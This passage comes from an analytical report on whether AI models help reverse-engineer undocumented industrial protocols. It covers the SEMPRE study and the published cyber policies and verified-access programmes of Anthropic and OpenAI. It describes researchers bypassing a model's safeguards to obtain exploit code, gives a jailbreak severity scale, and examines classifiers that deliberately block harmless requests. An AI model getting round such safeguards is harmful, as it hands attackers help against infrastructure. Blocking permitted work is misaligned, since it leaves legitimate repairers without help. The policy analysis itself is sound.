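The most direct evidence comes from an academic paper, *SEMPRE* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A protocol message consists of fields, such as a carton count or a command. Anyone reverse-engineering a protocol has to find where each field begins and ends, and then what it is for. *SEMPRE* presents a system that does both with the help of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. The system needs a message and a copy of a program that can interpret it. It observes how the program handles each part of the message, and o3 uses this evidence to propose the fields and their meanings, then revises its proposals.

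The team scored the results with a measure called F1. It combines precision (P), the share of proposed fields that are correct, with recall (R), the share of real fields that the system finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

SEMPRE found 75% of the fields in eight well-known protocols, four of them industrial (recall), and 77% of the fields it proposed were right (precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.76 out of 1. None of six older tools reached 0.40. One of them found 60% of the fields, but fewer than a quarter of its proposals were right. SEMPRE was less accurate about what the fields meant, correctly identifying the data type in 62% of the labelled fields and the function in 61%.

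All eight protocols are described in public sources, which o3 had probably seen in training. This includes S7, thanks to the outsiders who worked it out. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the test and told o3 not to use anything it knew about the protocols. These are the F1 scores for finding fields in the four industrial protocols:

| Protocol | o3 alone | o3 alone, prior knowledge forbidden | SEMPRE | SEMPRE, prior knowledge forbidden |
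|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| S7 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| EtherNet/IP | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| DNP3 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

On S7, o3 alone did well until it had to ignore its prior knowledge of the protocol, which suggests that it had mostly been recalling other people's reverse engineering. SEMPRE found the S7 fields equally well with or without that knowledge, because it had evidence from the program. But its score for working out what the fields did fell from 0.64 to 0.35 without prior knowledge, and from 0.74 to 0.43 across all eight protocols. Studying a program can apparently make up for missing documentation in dividing a message into fields, but much less so in interpreting them.

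The scores are not very reliable to the second decimal place. Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not remove that knowledge, and o3 alone scored higher on DNP3 after the instruction. In a preliminary trial, o3 scored below 0.50 on S7, compared with 0.80 in the later test. SEMPRE's DNP3 scores may be too low because, with limits on input length, o3 received less than a tenth of the evidence from the program.

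Xu and colleagues also tested SEMPRE on three undocumented protocols. It did better than the strongest older tool on all three, and better than o3 alone on two. This is the only one of these tests that clearly involved undocumented protocols, and it covered just 26 messages, which the team recorded from ordinary software. SEMPRE was more successful with Mirai, malware that takes over devices such as cameras and routers, and found every field boundary in nine of ten messages. But Mirai's source code is public, so o3 may have been trained on it too.

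### What three correct fields in four are worth

An integrator who gets three out of four fields right has a useful start. A field that goes up by one whenever a carton passes is probably the carton count, and the integrator can check this against the old control panel and correct a wrong guess before anyone relies on it. Sending commands is riskier, because a misunderstood field might start a motor when the integrator meant to stop one.

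Attackers who use AI models get the same protocol errors. These errors give some protection against a precise attack like the one planned in Saudi Arabia, but not much against crude sabotage, which can succeed despite them.

A confident early mistake can also distort the rest of SEMPRE's results, because the system keeps the answers in which o3 is most confident and fits the others around them. Xu and colleagues report this problem with S7, where one message sits inside another and errors in the outer layer can spread inward. The paper's analysis shows only that the revisions eventually stop, provided that the confident answers are reliable and no accepted revision makes matters worse. Despite a claim in the introduction, it does not prove that the method reaches a local optimum, meaning a solution that no small change would improve.

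The authors name other limits. SEMPRE recognises only six kinds of function, far fewer than real protocols contain. It cannot separate several meanings packed into a single byte (a small unit of data), a common practice in machinery. A maker could also defeat it by scrambling how its software handles messages. SEMPRE cannot work from recorded messages alone, so an integrator whose supplier has disappeared would still need a copy of the engineering software or of the PLC's own program, and may not have either.

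A newer model would probably do better than o3, though nobody appears to have published the same test with one. An older model is already enough for some purposes. The team got comparable results when it replaced o3 with DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download and run without a company's safeguards. The team also published SEMPRE's code. A skilled attacker could therefore still get this level of help if a company made its assistant refuse all protocol analysis. The refusals would mostly inconvenience people who rely on the assistant because they can't set up such a system themselves, including many repairers but also some would-be attackers.

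*Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 48 peer-reviewed studies published up to July 2026, on programs of many kinds as well as protocols. It describes the field as promising but immature, because models invent details and other researchers often struggle to reproduce the results. The studies also differ so much in how far experts were involved that it is hard to tell what the model contributed, a problem Forescout's experiment shares. Because peer review takes months, the review reflects older models, so it is more useful for understanding the weaknesses of such experiments than for judging what current models can do.

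### Help for defenders

Defenders often need only an explanation of a message, which is simpler than reverse engineering. *Use AI to empower OT SOC analysis* (Laskov, 2026) describes PAIEL, a tool from a Panasonic research team for analysts in a security operations centre, where staff watch an organisation's networks for signs of attack. When an analyst comes across an unfamiliar industrial message, a language model explains it and gives background. The protocols have enough public documentation for this, but no analyst can know them all, and an incident leaves little time for reading manuals. Laskov says his own team does something similar for some tasks.

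The tool saves time without revealing anything new, so the added risk is small. Accuracy matters more here than secrecy, because a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to ignore an attack or to shut down a working production line over a harmless message. The errors in SEMPRE's results are a good reason for a person to check the explanation before anyone stops a process.

This approach relies on documentation, so it doesn't work for an undocumented protocol until somebody has worked out the protocol. A system like SEMPRE could shorten that work, which took Steve Miller six weeks for TriStation, and defenders could use it before an attack instead of after one.

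AFCEA's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, worked with Anthropic on ALOHA, a system that uses Claude to reproduce complex attacks faster and more cheaply so that researchers can develop defences against them. ALOHA is more clearly dual use than Panasonic's tool, since it might reproduce attacks for anyone who can run it. The researchers hope to release it as open-source software. Attackers could then download it, as they did Snap7, but they would still need access to a model that would carry out the attacks.

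## Rules about requests: the published policies of Anthropic and OpenAI

Whether a model will help with an attack depends partly on the rules its developer sets. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish such rules. Anthropic sorts requests mainly by the kind of work, and some of its entries concern industrial systems. OpenAI pays more attention to how detailed an answer would be and whether the user has revealed a harmful purpose. Neither company appears to have a rule for an integrator who needs to work out an old PLC's protocol.

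### Four categories of cyber work

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, and Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous.

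In July, Anthropic published a list of what these classifiers should and should not block. It has four categories:

- prohibited use, which offers attackers far more than defenders, such as writing malware or hiding from security software
- high-risk dual use, which security professionals do every day but which imitates an attack, such as penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses)
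- low-risk dual use, which leans towards defence, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find
- benign use, such as debugging, analysing logs and reverse-engineering malware

Anthropic intends to block everything in the prohibited category. It also expects to block high-risk work "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". Its classifiers allow many low-risk requests but still block a large fraction. They are meant to allow benign work but sometimes block it by mistake.

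The prohibited category includes "cyber-physical sabotage", the use of computers to manipulate physical processes such as power, water or transport. Triton clearly belongs there. The high-risk category includes security assessments of industrial control systems, from PLCs to safety systems like the one at Petro Rabigh. It also includes "OT protocol abuse", with four published standards as examples.

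Much honest industrial research therefore falls into categories that Fable 5 should block. Forescout's attempt to move an attack from one WAGO controller to another was exploit development, which is high-risk. Nozomi's reconstruction of Triton might count as malware development, which is prohibited. Anthropic accepts that high-risk work is often legitimate and writes that its legitimacy depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation.

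The list has no entry for analysing a protocol to repair a machine or connect it to another. An integrator's request could be classed as debugging or general networking, which are both benign, or as OT protocol abuse. "Abuse" suggests a harmful purpose, but a classifier's input is recorded messages and a question about them, which may be identical for an integrator and an intruder.

Steve Miller's work on TriStation shows how odd the gap is. He started from malware, so his work would count as benign. An engineer who had worked out the protocol from Schneider's own software a year earlier would have fit no category, although the resulting description would have been much the same and defenders could have used it before the attack. There is a sensible reason to favour malware analysis, since the attackers already have the malware, but it means the clearest permission to study a protocol comes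 after somebody has attacked through it.

Midnight Blue's radio research would also have been hard to classify, because a secret cipher in police and pipeline radios has something in common with both low-risk and high-risk work. Testing cryptographic protocols for research counts as low-risk, but the two examples given, SSL and TLS, are open standards that protect web traffic. Security assessments of the core of telephone networks count as high-risk.

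### Changes since July

In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* applied the same two blocked categories, prohibited and high-risk, to the company's other main models. Anthropic warned that the classifiers might change, and it has since released several newer models. Its help pages describe the newer models' limits more briefly than the July list did.

By October the position on malware had shifted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page about access for security professionals, said that the company's general models could review code and look for flaws in the user's own source code, but that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis. A later version of the page, which covers Mythos 5.2, lists malware analysis among the activities open to users whose identity and work Anthropic has checked. Malware analysis, which Fable 5's classifiers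 were supposed to leave alone in July, may now require an application. This could be a change of policy or a franker description of what the classifiers had already been blocking.

The permission to examine one's own source code is of little use to plant owners, who seldom have the source code of the equipment they bought. Neither version of the page mentions protocol analysis for repair. Physical-world damage remains prohibited even for verified users.

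### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Developers usually try to minimize false positives, the legitimate requests that a classifier blocks, but Anthropic deliberately accepts some. It sets its classifiers to allow only requests that look very clearly safe, so they also block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band of blocked requests the "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

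The margin catches harmful requests that a more lenient classifier would mistake for harmless. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, unusual ways of phrasing a request that get past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour. Anthropic argues that if the classifier's boundary is set so that it also blocks many harmless requests, someone who gets just past it usually gets something harmless.

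When a classifier stops a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an older, weaker model answers instead (Claude Opus 4.8 in July). Anthropic explains on another help page that the older model has its own safeguards and may block the request too. A weaker model may be enough to help the integrator label a few simple fields in a message, but it would help less with a complicated protocol, where the integrator most needs a strong model.

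### Complaints about Fable 5

Users soon found blocks that were hard to defend. A journalist reported in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that a weaker model answered the question "What is protein?", although Fable 5 answered it normally soon afterwards. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, an unsigned news summary, describes one bug report about a session in which the user had typed only "hello!" and another from someone who wanted to edit the résumé of an application security architect.

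The résumé case is the most relevant to people who work in security, because it suggests that the subject alone can trigger a block. But these cases are anecdotes, and none involves industrial equipment. Even if Fable 5 blocked fewer than 5% of sessions overall, it could block a far higher share for people who work mainly on PLC weaknesses.

Anthropic defends this by saying it could not otherwise have released the model so widely. Understanding AI notes that Fable 5 would have the same hacking ability as Mythos without safeguards. Anthropic writes that it knew the false positives would frustrate users and accepted them so that the public could have the model's other abilities. It made the same choice in biology and later retrained the classifier there to let more harmless work through, so a wide margin need not be permanent.

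The company did apologise for a related decision. It had limited Fable 5's help with developing AI models in a way users could not see, and after protests it made those limits visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), while warning that false positives might increase as the company refined its classifiers. The apology did not concern cybersecurity, but hidden limits would be especially bad in industrial work. An integrator who did not know that an answer had been deliberately weakened might act on it and start the wrong motor, instead of looking for help elsewhere.

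Anthropic's reason for the wide margin is strong when a request involves finding unknown flaws, because few other models could do that equally well. It is weaker when a request involves explaining recorded messages, because the older o3 could already do part of that work in the SEMPRE tests.

### Measuring risk against existing tools

Three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on both new models, and Anthropic suspended them. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that weaker ones, including a competitor's, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

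The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which includes work such as building a gateway for an old PLC.

Anthropic argued in its defence that a model adds danger only to the extent that it gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere. One boundary in the July list is also based on this idea, called uplift. Helping to find a flaw is low-risk if other widely available models can find it and high-risk if they would miss it.

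Anthropic worked the idea out further in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it published with the list. The scale combines four scores:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks it works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
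- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique

The sum determines a severity level from 0 to 4, each several times worse than the one below. Anthropic can raise the result but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however easy it is to use.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the capability gain is zero, because every security scanner already detects it.

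This principle favours helping with S7, because libraries for the protocol are already freely available. Before the Triton attack, almost everything in an explanation of TriStation would have been new to an attacker, and the same is true of the packaging line's PLC. Its owner needs help because there is no manual, but the lack of a manual also makes an explanation more useful to an attacker.

An assistant that considered only published material would overstate this problem, because attackers can also reverse-engineer protocols themselves. By Forescout's figures, help with a simple protocol would save a professional at most two weeks, though it would save a beginner much more. An assistant that could quickly extract secret ciphers like TETRA's would offer something hardly anyone could otherwise get.

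Anthropic's scale applies to jailbreaks, not individual requests, but its question about breadth is also useful for a protocol. A description of a safety controller used by refineries around the world gives an attacker many more targets than a description of a PLC that remains in use in a dozen factories.

Anthropic considers it beneficial to let Fable 5 find and fix a flaw if many other models could find it too. This reasoning has a weakness when several companies use it, because a few careless releases then give the others a reason to loosen their restrictions, even though nobody has judged the result to be safe. But a company that ignored what its competitors offer would turn away honest users while attackers used other models.

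It is also hard to establish what other tools can do with an obscure PLC. Anyone can check whether scanners detect Log4Shell, but most industrial protocols have no comparable test. The SEMPRE study barely covered undocumented protocols. An assistant can search for a public description of a protocol, but finding none doesn't show whether a competent attacker would need a day or a year to reverse-engineer it.

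### OpenAI's rules on detail and intent

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI has revised it since that October 2025 version. The changes described in the company's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and how models present their own limits, so the rules on cyber help have probably stayed much the same.

OpenAI prohibits, without exception, using its models to create cyber weapons, which it groups with biological and nuclear weapons. Another rule bars the models from giving detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property. When information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts without step-by-step instructions.

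This distinction works better for explosives than for unauthenticated protocols. A general account of how a bomb works leaves out most of what a builder needs, but someone with a correct description of how an old panel stops a conveyor belt needs almost no further information to stop it. If the model removed every detail that could cause harm, the integrator would get an answer too vague to build anything with. Taken literally, the rule would even prevent ordinary help with programming a PLC, which OpenAI presumably does not intend, because almost any command to a machine could hurt someone.

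The rule on intent is more favourable to repairers. A model should refuse if the user reveals an illicit purpose. If the purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids helping, it should assume good intentions and help. OpenAI adds that the model should never ask users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. A liar could answer such questions as easily as an honest engineer.

The ban still allows questions that make the help safer. An assistant can ask whether a PLC is on a test bench because the answer changes what it should advise. If the user says the PLC is running a boiler, a careful engineer would decline to suggest an experiment, and the question would lead to a partial refusal after all. That seems defensible, since the assistant asked about the equipment and not the user's motives.

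OpenAI also lets models translate, summarise or reformat restricted material that a user has supplied, because someone who already has it gains little. This applies the baseline principle to one user instead of the whole market. The exception would cover turning a leaked protocol manual into a table, though copyright might be a separate obstacle. But the model isn't allowed to infer missing parts of restricted material, and reverse engineering consists of inferring missing parts. The exception would therefore not help the integrator if OpenAI regards a description of the protocol as restricted, and the integrator doesn't need it if OpenAI regards a recording from a PLC as ordinary data.

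OpenAI does not claim that outsiders can predict every answer from these rules. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions, that monitoring and enforcement happen outside the model, and that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation". OpenAI's models may therefore refuse industrial requests that the public text seems to allow. Comparison with Anthropic is also uneven, because Anthropic has described one set of classifiers in detail and OpenAI has described general behaviour.

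### OpenAI's rules on infrastructure

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are rules for users. They ban destroying or compromising "another's system or property", including malicious cyber activity, and attempting to infringe intellectual property. They also ban "unsolicited safety testing" but don't specify whose systems. This probably means OpenAI's own, but a broader reading would cover research like Midnight Blue's, which ETSI never asked for.

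These policies list critical infrastructure among the areas where users may not automate high-stakes actions without human review. This would bar a water company from letting an AI agent run its pumps unsupervised. The rule is useful against accidents such as the one that destroyed Forescout's PLC, but it doesn't apply to someone who asks what a pump's messages mean.

OpenAI's stated concerns about its strongest models also don't fit industrial equipment well. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber ability, so OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in "hardened critical systems", or carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. Many PLCs are critical but not hardened, so an attacker may not need an unknown flaw. Anthropic's entry on OT protocol abuse covers that kind of attack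 more directly.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. The overview does not include the criteria for flagging someone. A researcher who asks about PLC weaknesses every day might be flagged, and the model could then refuse questions it would answer for other users.

### Four requests under both sets of rules

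The table applies Anthropic's July list and the public rules of OpenAI to four invented requests.

| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An integrator asks what the recorded messages between an old PLC and its control panel mean. | No answer: possibly benign debugging, possibly high-risk protocol abuse | No clear answer: unclear intent favours helping, but the limit on detail may apply |
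| A bakery asks how to get past a lost password on its own PLC, which is on a test bench. | High-risk, so probably blocked | No clear answer: the system is the bakery's own, but the copyright position is doubtful |
| A tester hired by a waterworks asks for a program to prove that an outsider could stop a pump. | High-risk, so blocked for unverified users | No clear answer: the purpose is legitimate, but the program could cause harm |
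| A user asks how to make a refinery run unsafely while its screens look normal. | Prohibited | Refused |

The two companies agree only on the refinery. For the integrator, both leave the decision to a model or a classifier. Anthropic could settle much of the integrator's case by adding interoperability work to the list, perhaps limited to explaining messages and reading values. An attacker could claim to be doing such work, but could also claim to be debugging, which Anthropic already permits.

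The policies restrict the bakery most relative to the danger it poses. Anthropic's high-risk category includes authentication bypasses, with no exception for owners or for equipment that can't hurt anyone. An exception for owners would be easy to abuse, since a model can't verify who owns a PLC. OpenAI's ban on compromising another's system is less restrictive for owners, but its rule on intellectual property raises the same uncertainty as section 1201.

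The tester's request is the hardest to judge from its wording, because a criminal could ask for the same program in the same words. The main difference would be the tester's contract with the waterworks. Anthropic blocks the request unless it has checked the person beforehand. The program is both detailed instructions for causing harm and ordinary professional work, and under OpenAI's published rules the model would have to decide which to treat it as.

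The refinery request is easy to judge because the user stated the aim. The Triton attackers would have had no reason to state theirs, and a question about their faulty program could pass for ordinary debugging under both sets of rules. Anthropic prohibits debugging malware, but a classifier can apply that rule only if it recognises the program as malware.

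## Rules about people: verified access programmes

A criminal and a tester working for a waterworks can send an assistant the same request, so Anthropic and OpenAI both let people show in advance who they are. In a verified access programme, the company checks a person's or an organisation's identity and work, then blocks fewer of their requests. Both companies built their programmes for security professionals, so a utility's security staff can usually join. Repairers and integrators mostly can't, although they have some of the best reasons to ask about an undocumented protocol.

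### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October 2026, when the company divided it into three. Anthropic described the tiers this way in early December:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security monitoring, incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
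| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

To get Defense Access, an individual needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must supply its legal name, address and registration number, and attest that its staff use two-factor authentication and that it replaces the keys its software uses to reach Claude at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require a phishing-resistant login method and will stop accepting those keys.

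Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and controls on outgoing network traffic. A testing firm must show one credential from a list that includes professional accreditation and recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without any of these can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent contract, test report or client reference. A company's own test team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand.

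Anthropic keeps the data of everyone in the programme so that it can look for misuse, though organisations that already have an exemption for its strongest models can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

Whatever the tier, Anthropic does not allow extortion, election interference, physical damage, attacks that wipe data or wreck devices on a large scale, or denial of service (making a system unavailable). It also rules out any request whose stated purpose is malicious. The ban on denial of service is awkward for industrial testers, because proving that an outsider could stop a pump means proving that an outsider could make it unavailable. Anthropic may tolerate this on a test bench, but its list has no such exception.

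### Testing critical infrastructure

Specialized Access is Anthropic's tier for authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Anthropic says that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation, and that Defense Access suits most operators.

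This much caution is easy to defend for a national power grid. The boundary is less clear for a small town's waterworks. Its pumps are critical infrastructure, but Anthropic reserves the top tier for teams that test "systemically important infrastructure", and a few pumps may not meet that description. Anthropic also lists evidence that infrastructure operators should submit for Red Team Access, so their own test teams can evidently join that tier too. It does not explain which of the operators' systems those teams may then test.

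The tier required can also depend on where a PLC is used. A firm might be able to test a packaging line's controller with Red Team Access but need Specialized Access for the same model at a waterworks. This distinction makes sense for tests on working equipment, because a mistake at the waterworks affects more people, but it makes less sense for product research, because a flaw in one PLC is also in the other.

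### OpenAI's programme since February 2026

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find flaws in "my code" might come from someone who wants to fix them or exploit them. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group.

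In April OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which was giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that objective identity checks were a fairer basis for access.

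The April announcement also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for the highest tiers. It could do binary reverse engineering, which is the analysis of compiled software without its source code. Dragon Sector did this kind of work on the Polish trains. A plant owner needs such analysis when the only record of a protocol is the software that uses it.

OpenAI has since changed how it classifies binary reverse engineering. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) included it in the work any approved defender could do with the company's general model. By November, an OpenAI help page listed reverse engineering under authorised offensive testing, alongside penetration testing and exploit development. A later version of the page omits that list. An applicant who wants to decompile a controller's program to repair a machine can't tell which tier that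 requires.

The tiers got their current names in August, when OpenAI made the programme part of Daybreak, its range of security products. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general models for defensive work. Daybreak Red is open only to organisations and adds models trained for cybersecurity. Access to the newest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. An individual who applies for Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check, and log in with a physical security key. OpenAI limits both tiers to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test.

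The difference between Blue and Red is large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models carried out advanced requests, including some to bypass authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI chose requests that general models tend to refuse, so the 2.0% understates what Blue adds to everyday defence. But Blue seems to add almost nothing for authentication bypass, which includes getting past a lost PLC password. Blue also leaves the standard safeguards in place on the newest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

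OpenAI lets users it has checked do more with its models. In an example from May, the company asked three versions of its model to demonstrate a published flaw in web software. The standard version refused. The version for approved defenders wrote the demonstration but would not aim it at a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for the live system and tried it on a test service. Nothing in the request showed that the user had permission to attack that system, so OpenAI was relying on the user, whom it had checked, to make sure the target was authorised.

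### Four applicants

An engineer at a water utility notices unfamiliar messages going to a pump controller and wants to know whether they are an attack. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that by October attackers had hit hundreds of US water systems, and that many of the affected devices had default passwords or no password. Anthropic names infrastructure operators among the intended users of Defense Access, and incident response is one of its purposes. Daybreak Blue covers the same work on systems the utility runs. The engineer fits both programmes, provided an administrator at the utility applied before the incident. If the utility then wants to know whether an outsider could stop the pump, it will need a higher tier or an outside firm with access to one.

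An independent researcher who has bought a second-hand PLC only partly qualifies for verified access. Anthropic accepts individual researchers for Defense Access and counts their unpaid search for flaws, with coordinated disclosure, as internal use. They may confirm a flaw, but developing an exploit for it requires Red Team Access, which individuals can't get. OpenAI draws a similar line between Blue and Red. The researcher can get around this by forming a company, but Anthropic's route for small firms requires a year of registration and a second certified tester.

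As a consultancy, Midnight Blue would get verified access much more easily than Dragon Sector, a Polish hacking-contest team that was working for a paying client. Anthropic treats client work as external use, which needs another approval, and a company officer has to sign for it. Dragon Sector had no such officer, and its members' skill would not have made up for that.

A repair shop may not qualify at all, because repair is not security work. Anthropic warns that organisations whose main business is not defence may be ineligible. SPS, the Polish train workshop, could have proved its identity, its contract and the railway's ownership of the trains and still not have matched any tier. OpenAI's rule on permission is more favourable, since a letter from the railway would have met it. But OpenAI also restricts Daybreak to defensive cybersecurity, and getting a train to start fits that description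 only loosely.

The integrator on the packaging line has the same difficulty, and the machines also belong to its customers. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which a firm's own staff use Claude and the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. An integrator that delivers a gateway works this way, but Anthropic defines a managed service as security work for a customer. An integrator that also secures its customers' networks might qualify for that part of its business, and would then have to keep the gateway work separate. Approval takes about a week once the firm has a tier, and the firm must apply separately for each service.

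OpenAI excludes "customer-facing workflows" from Daybreak and refers firms that serve customers to a partner programme. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that may use the models for customer work. A five-person integrator is unlikely to be admitted soon. The participant terms in the Telugu version of OpenAI's application form mention only those integrators who support an approved government task or infrastructure that a government has validated as protected.

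Verified access programmes don't matter to a repairer or integrator as long as the ordinary assistant answers the question. If a classifier blocks the question, a penetration tester can apply for an exception, but an integrator can only switch to a weaker model or another company's.

### What an identity check adds

The argument for checking people is that a request often doesn't contain the fact that should decide whether to help. A maintenance engineer and the Triton attackers could both have asked why a program kept tripping a safety controller, and no classifier could tell them apart if their requests read the same. A company that relies on text alone has to choose between blocking the engineer and helping the attacker, and OpenAI's 1.5% shows which of these OpenAI tends to choose for advanced requests.

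Verification also gives users something to lose. Someone whose anonymous account is blocked can open another, but getting another passport or registered company is harder. OpenAI's terms require customers to report suspected misuse immediately and to cover third-party claims if anyone uses their access in breach of the rules, without the usual limits on liability. These terms should make a commercial testing firm careful about whom it gives access to, though they won't deter a foreign intelligence service.

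Identity is still weak evidence of purpose. Evgeny Gladkikh, the programmer charged over Triton, could have passed a passport check and named a real employer. Anthropic's other criteria might have stopped him. The company considers an applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access to them, and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A Russian institute with ties to the defence ministry would do badly on all of these, but a legitimate water utility in the same country might also do badly.

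### Small and foreign applicants

The main drawback of judging applicants by their surroundings is that an applicant like that waterworks can improve its passwords but can't change its government. For the top tier, even a utility in a friendly country has to accept a review involving the US government, though Anthropic writes that it is working with the government to admit more organisations abroad.

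Some applicants fail for more trivial reasons. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, someone apparently in Saudi Arabia, where the Triton attack took place, describes about ten failed attempts with an identity card and a passport, although OpenAI listed the country as supported. In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member since April describes having to open a new account to meet new security rules, completing the identity check, and then being turned away. OpenAI has also apologised for an error that made some members verify again, with no guarantee that they would regain access. Such complaints can't show how often checks fail, because people whose checks succeed rarely write about it, but a single failure could be serious for a utility in the middle of an attack.

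Small industrial operators have had some outside support. IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 technology, security and financial firms urged AI companies and governments to give infrastructure operators wider access to defensive models. In November the Operational Technology (OT) Cybersecurity Coalition, an American group, made a related case to Congress and the administration. The coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations. One of its three themes is bringing AI-enabled defences into OT environments. According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), the coalition also wants closer cooperation between AI developers, government agencies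 and operators, and better funding for operators with few resources.

The funding may matter as much for access as the cooperation does. A utility with one overworked technician could get Defense Access within days, but somebody has to manage its accounts and login devices and know what to ask. IANS's own experts made a similar point about the open letter, arguing that the hard part is turning AI capabilities into something operators are ready to use. John Strand, who owns a security testing firm, objected in The IT Nerd to reports of this kind in general. He considers the coalition's advice excellent but 15 or 20 years late, and thinks such guidance underestimates how hard it is to replace or even isolate old equipment. He is probably right, and his objection strengthens the case for helping operators with undocumented protocols, because an owner who must keep a controller for another decade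 needs to know what its messages mean.

### Stolen accounts and straying agents

A verified account is more useful to a thief than an ordinary one, which explains the hardware keys and the weekly replacement of digital keys. Anthropic also counts users in its upper tiers and suspends an organisation's access in its developer console if the number exceeds the limit. Defense Access has no default limit, and on Anthropic's Team plan it automatically covers every user. Verifying the company's identity does not protect against misuse by a dishonest employee among those users. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

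This problem is more serious for integrators because they have remote connections to many customers' plants. A thief who took over an integrator's computer could get both those connections and the less restricted assistant. This is a fair reason to ask more of integrators than of a repair shop with no remote access. It hardly justifies excluding them, since the thief would have the connections anyway, and those are more dangerous than the assistant.

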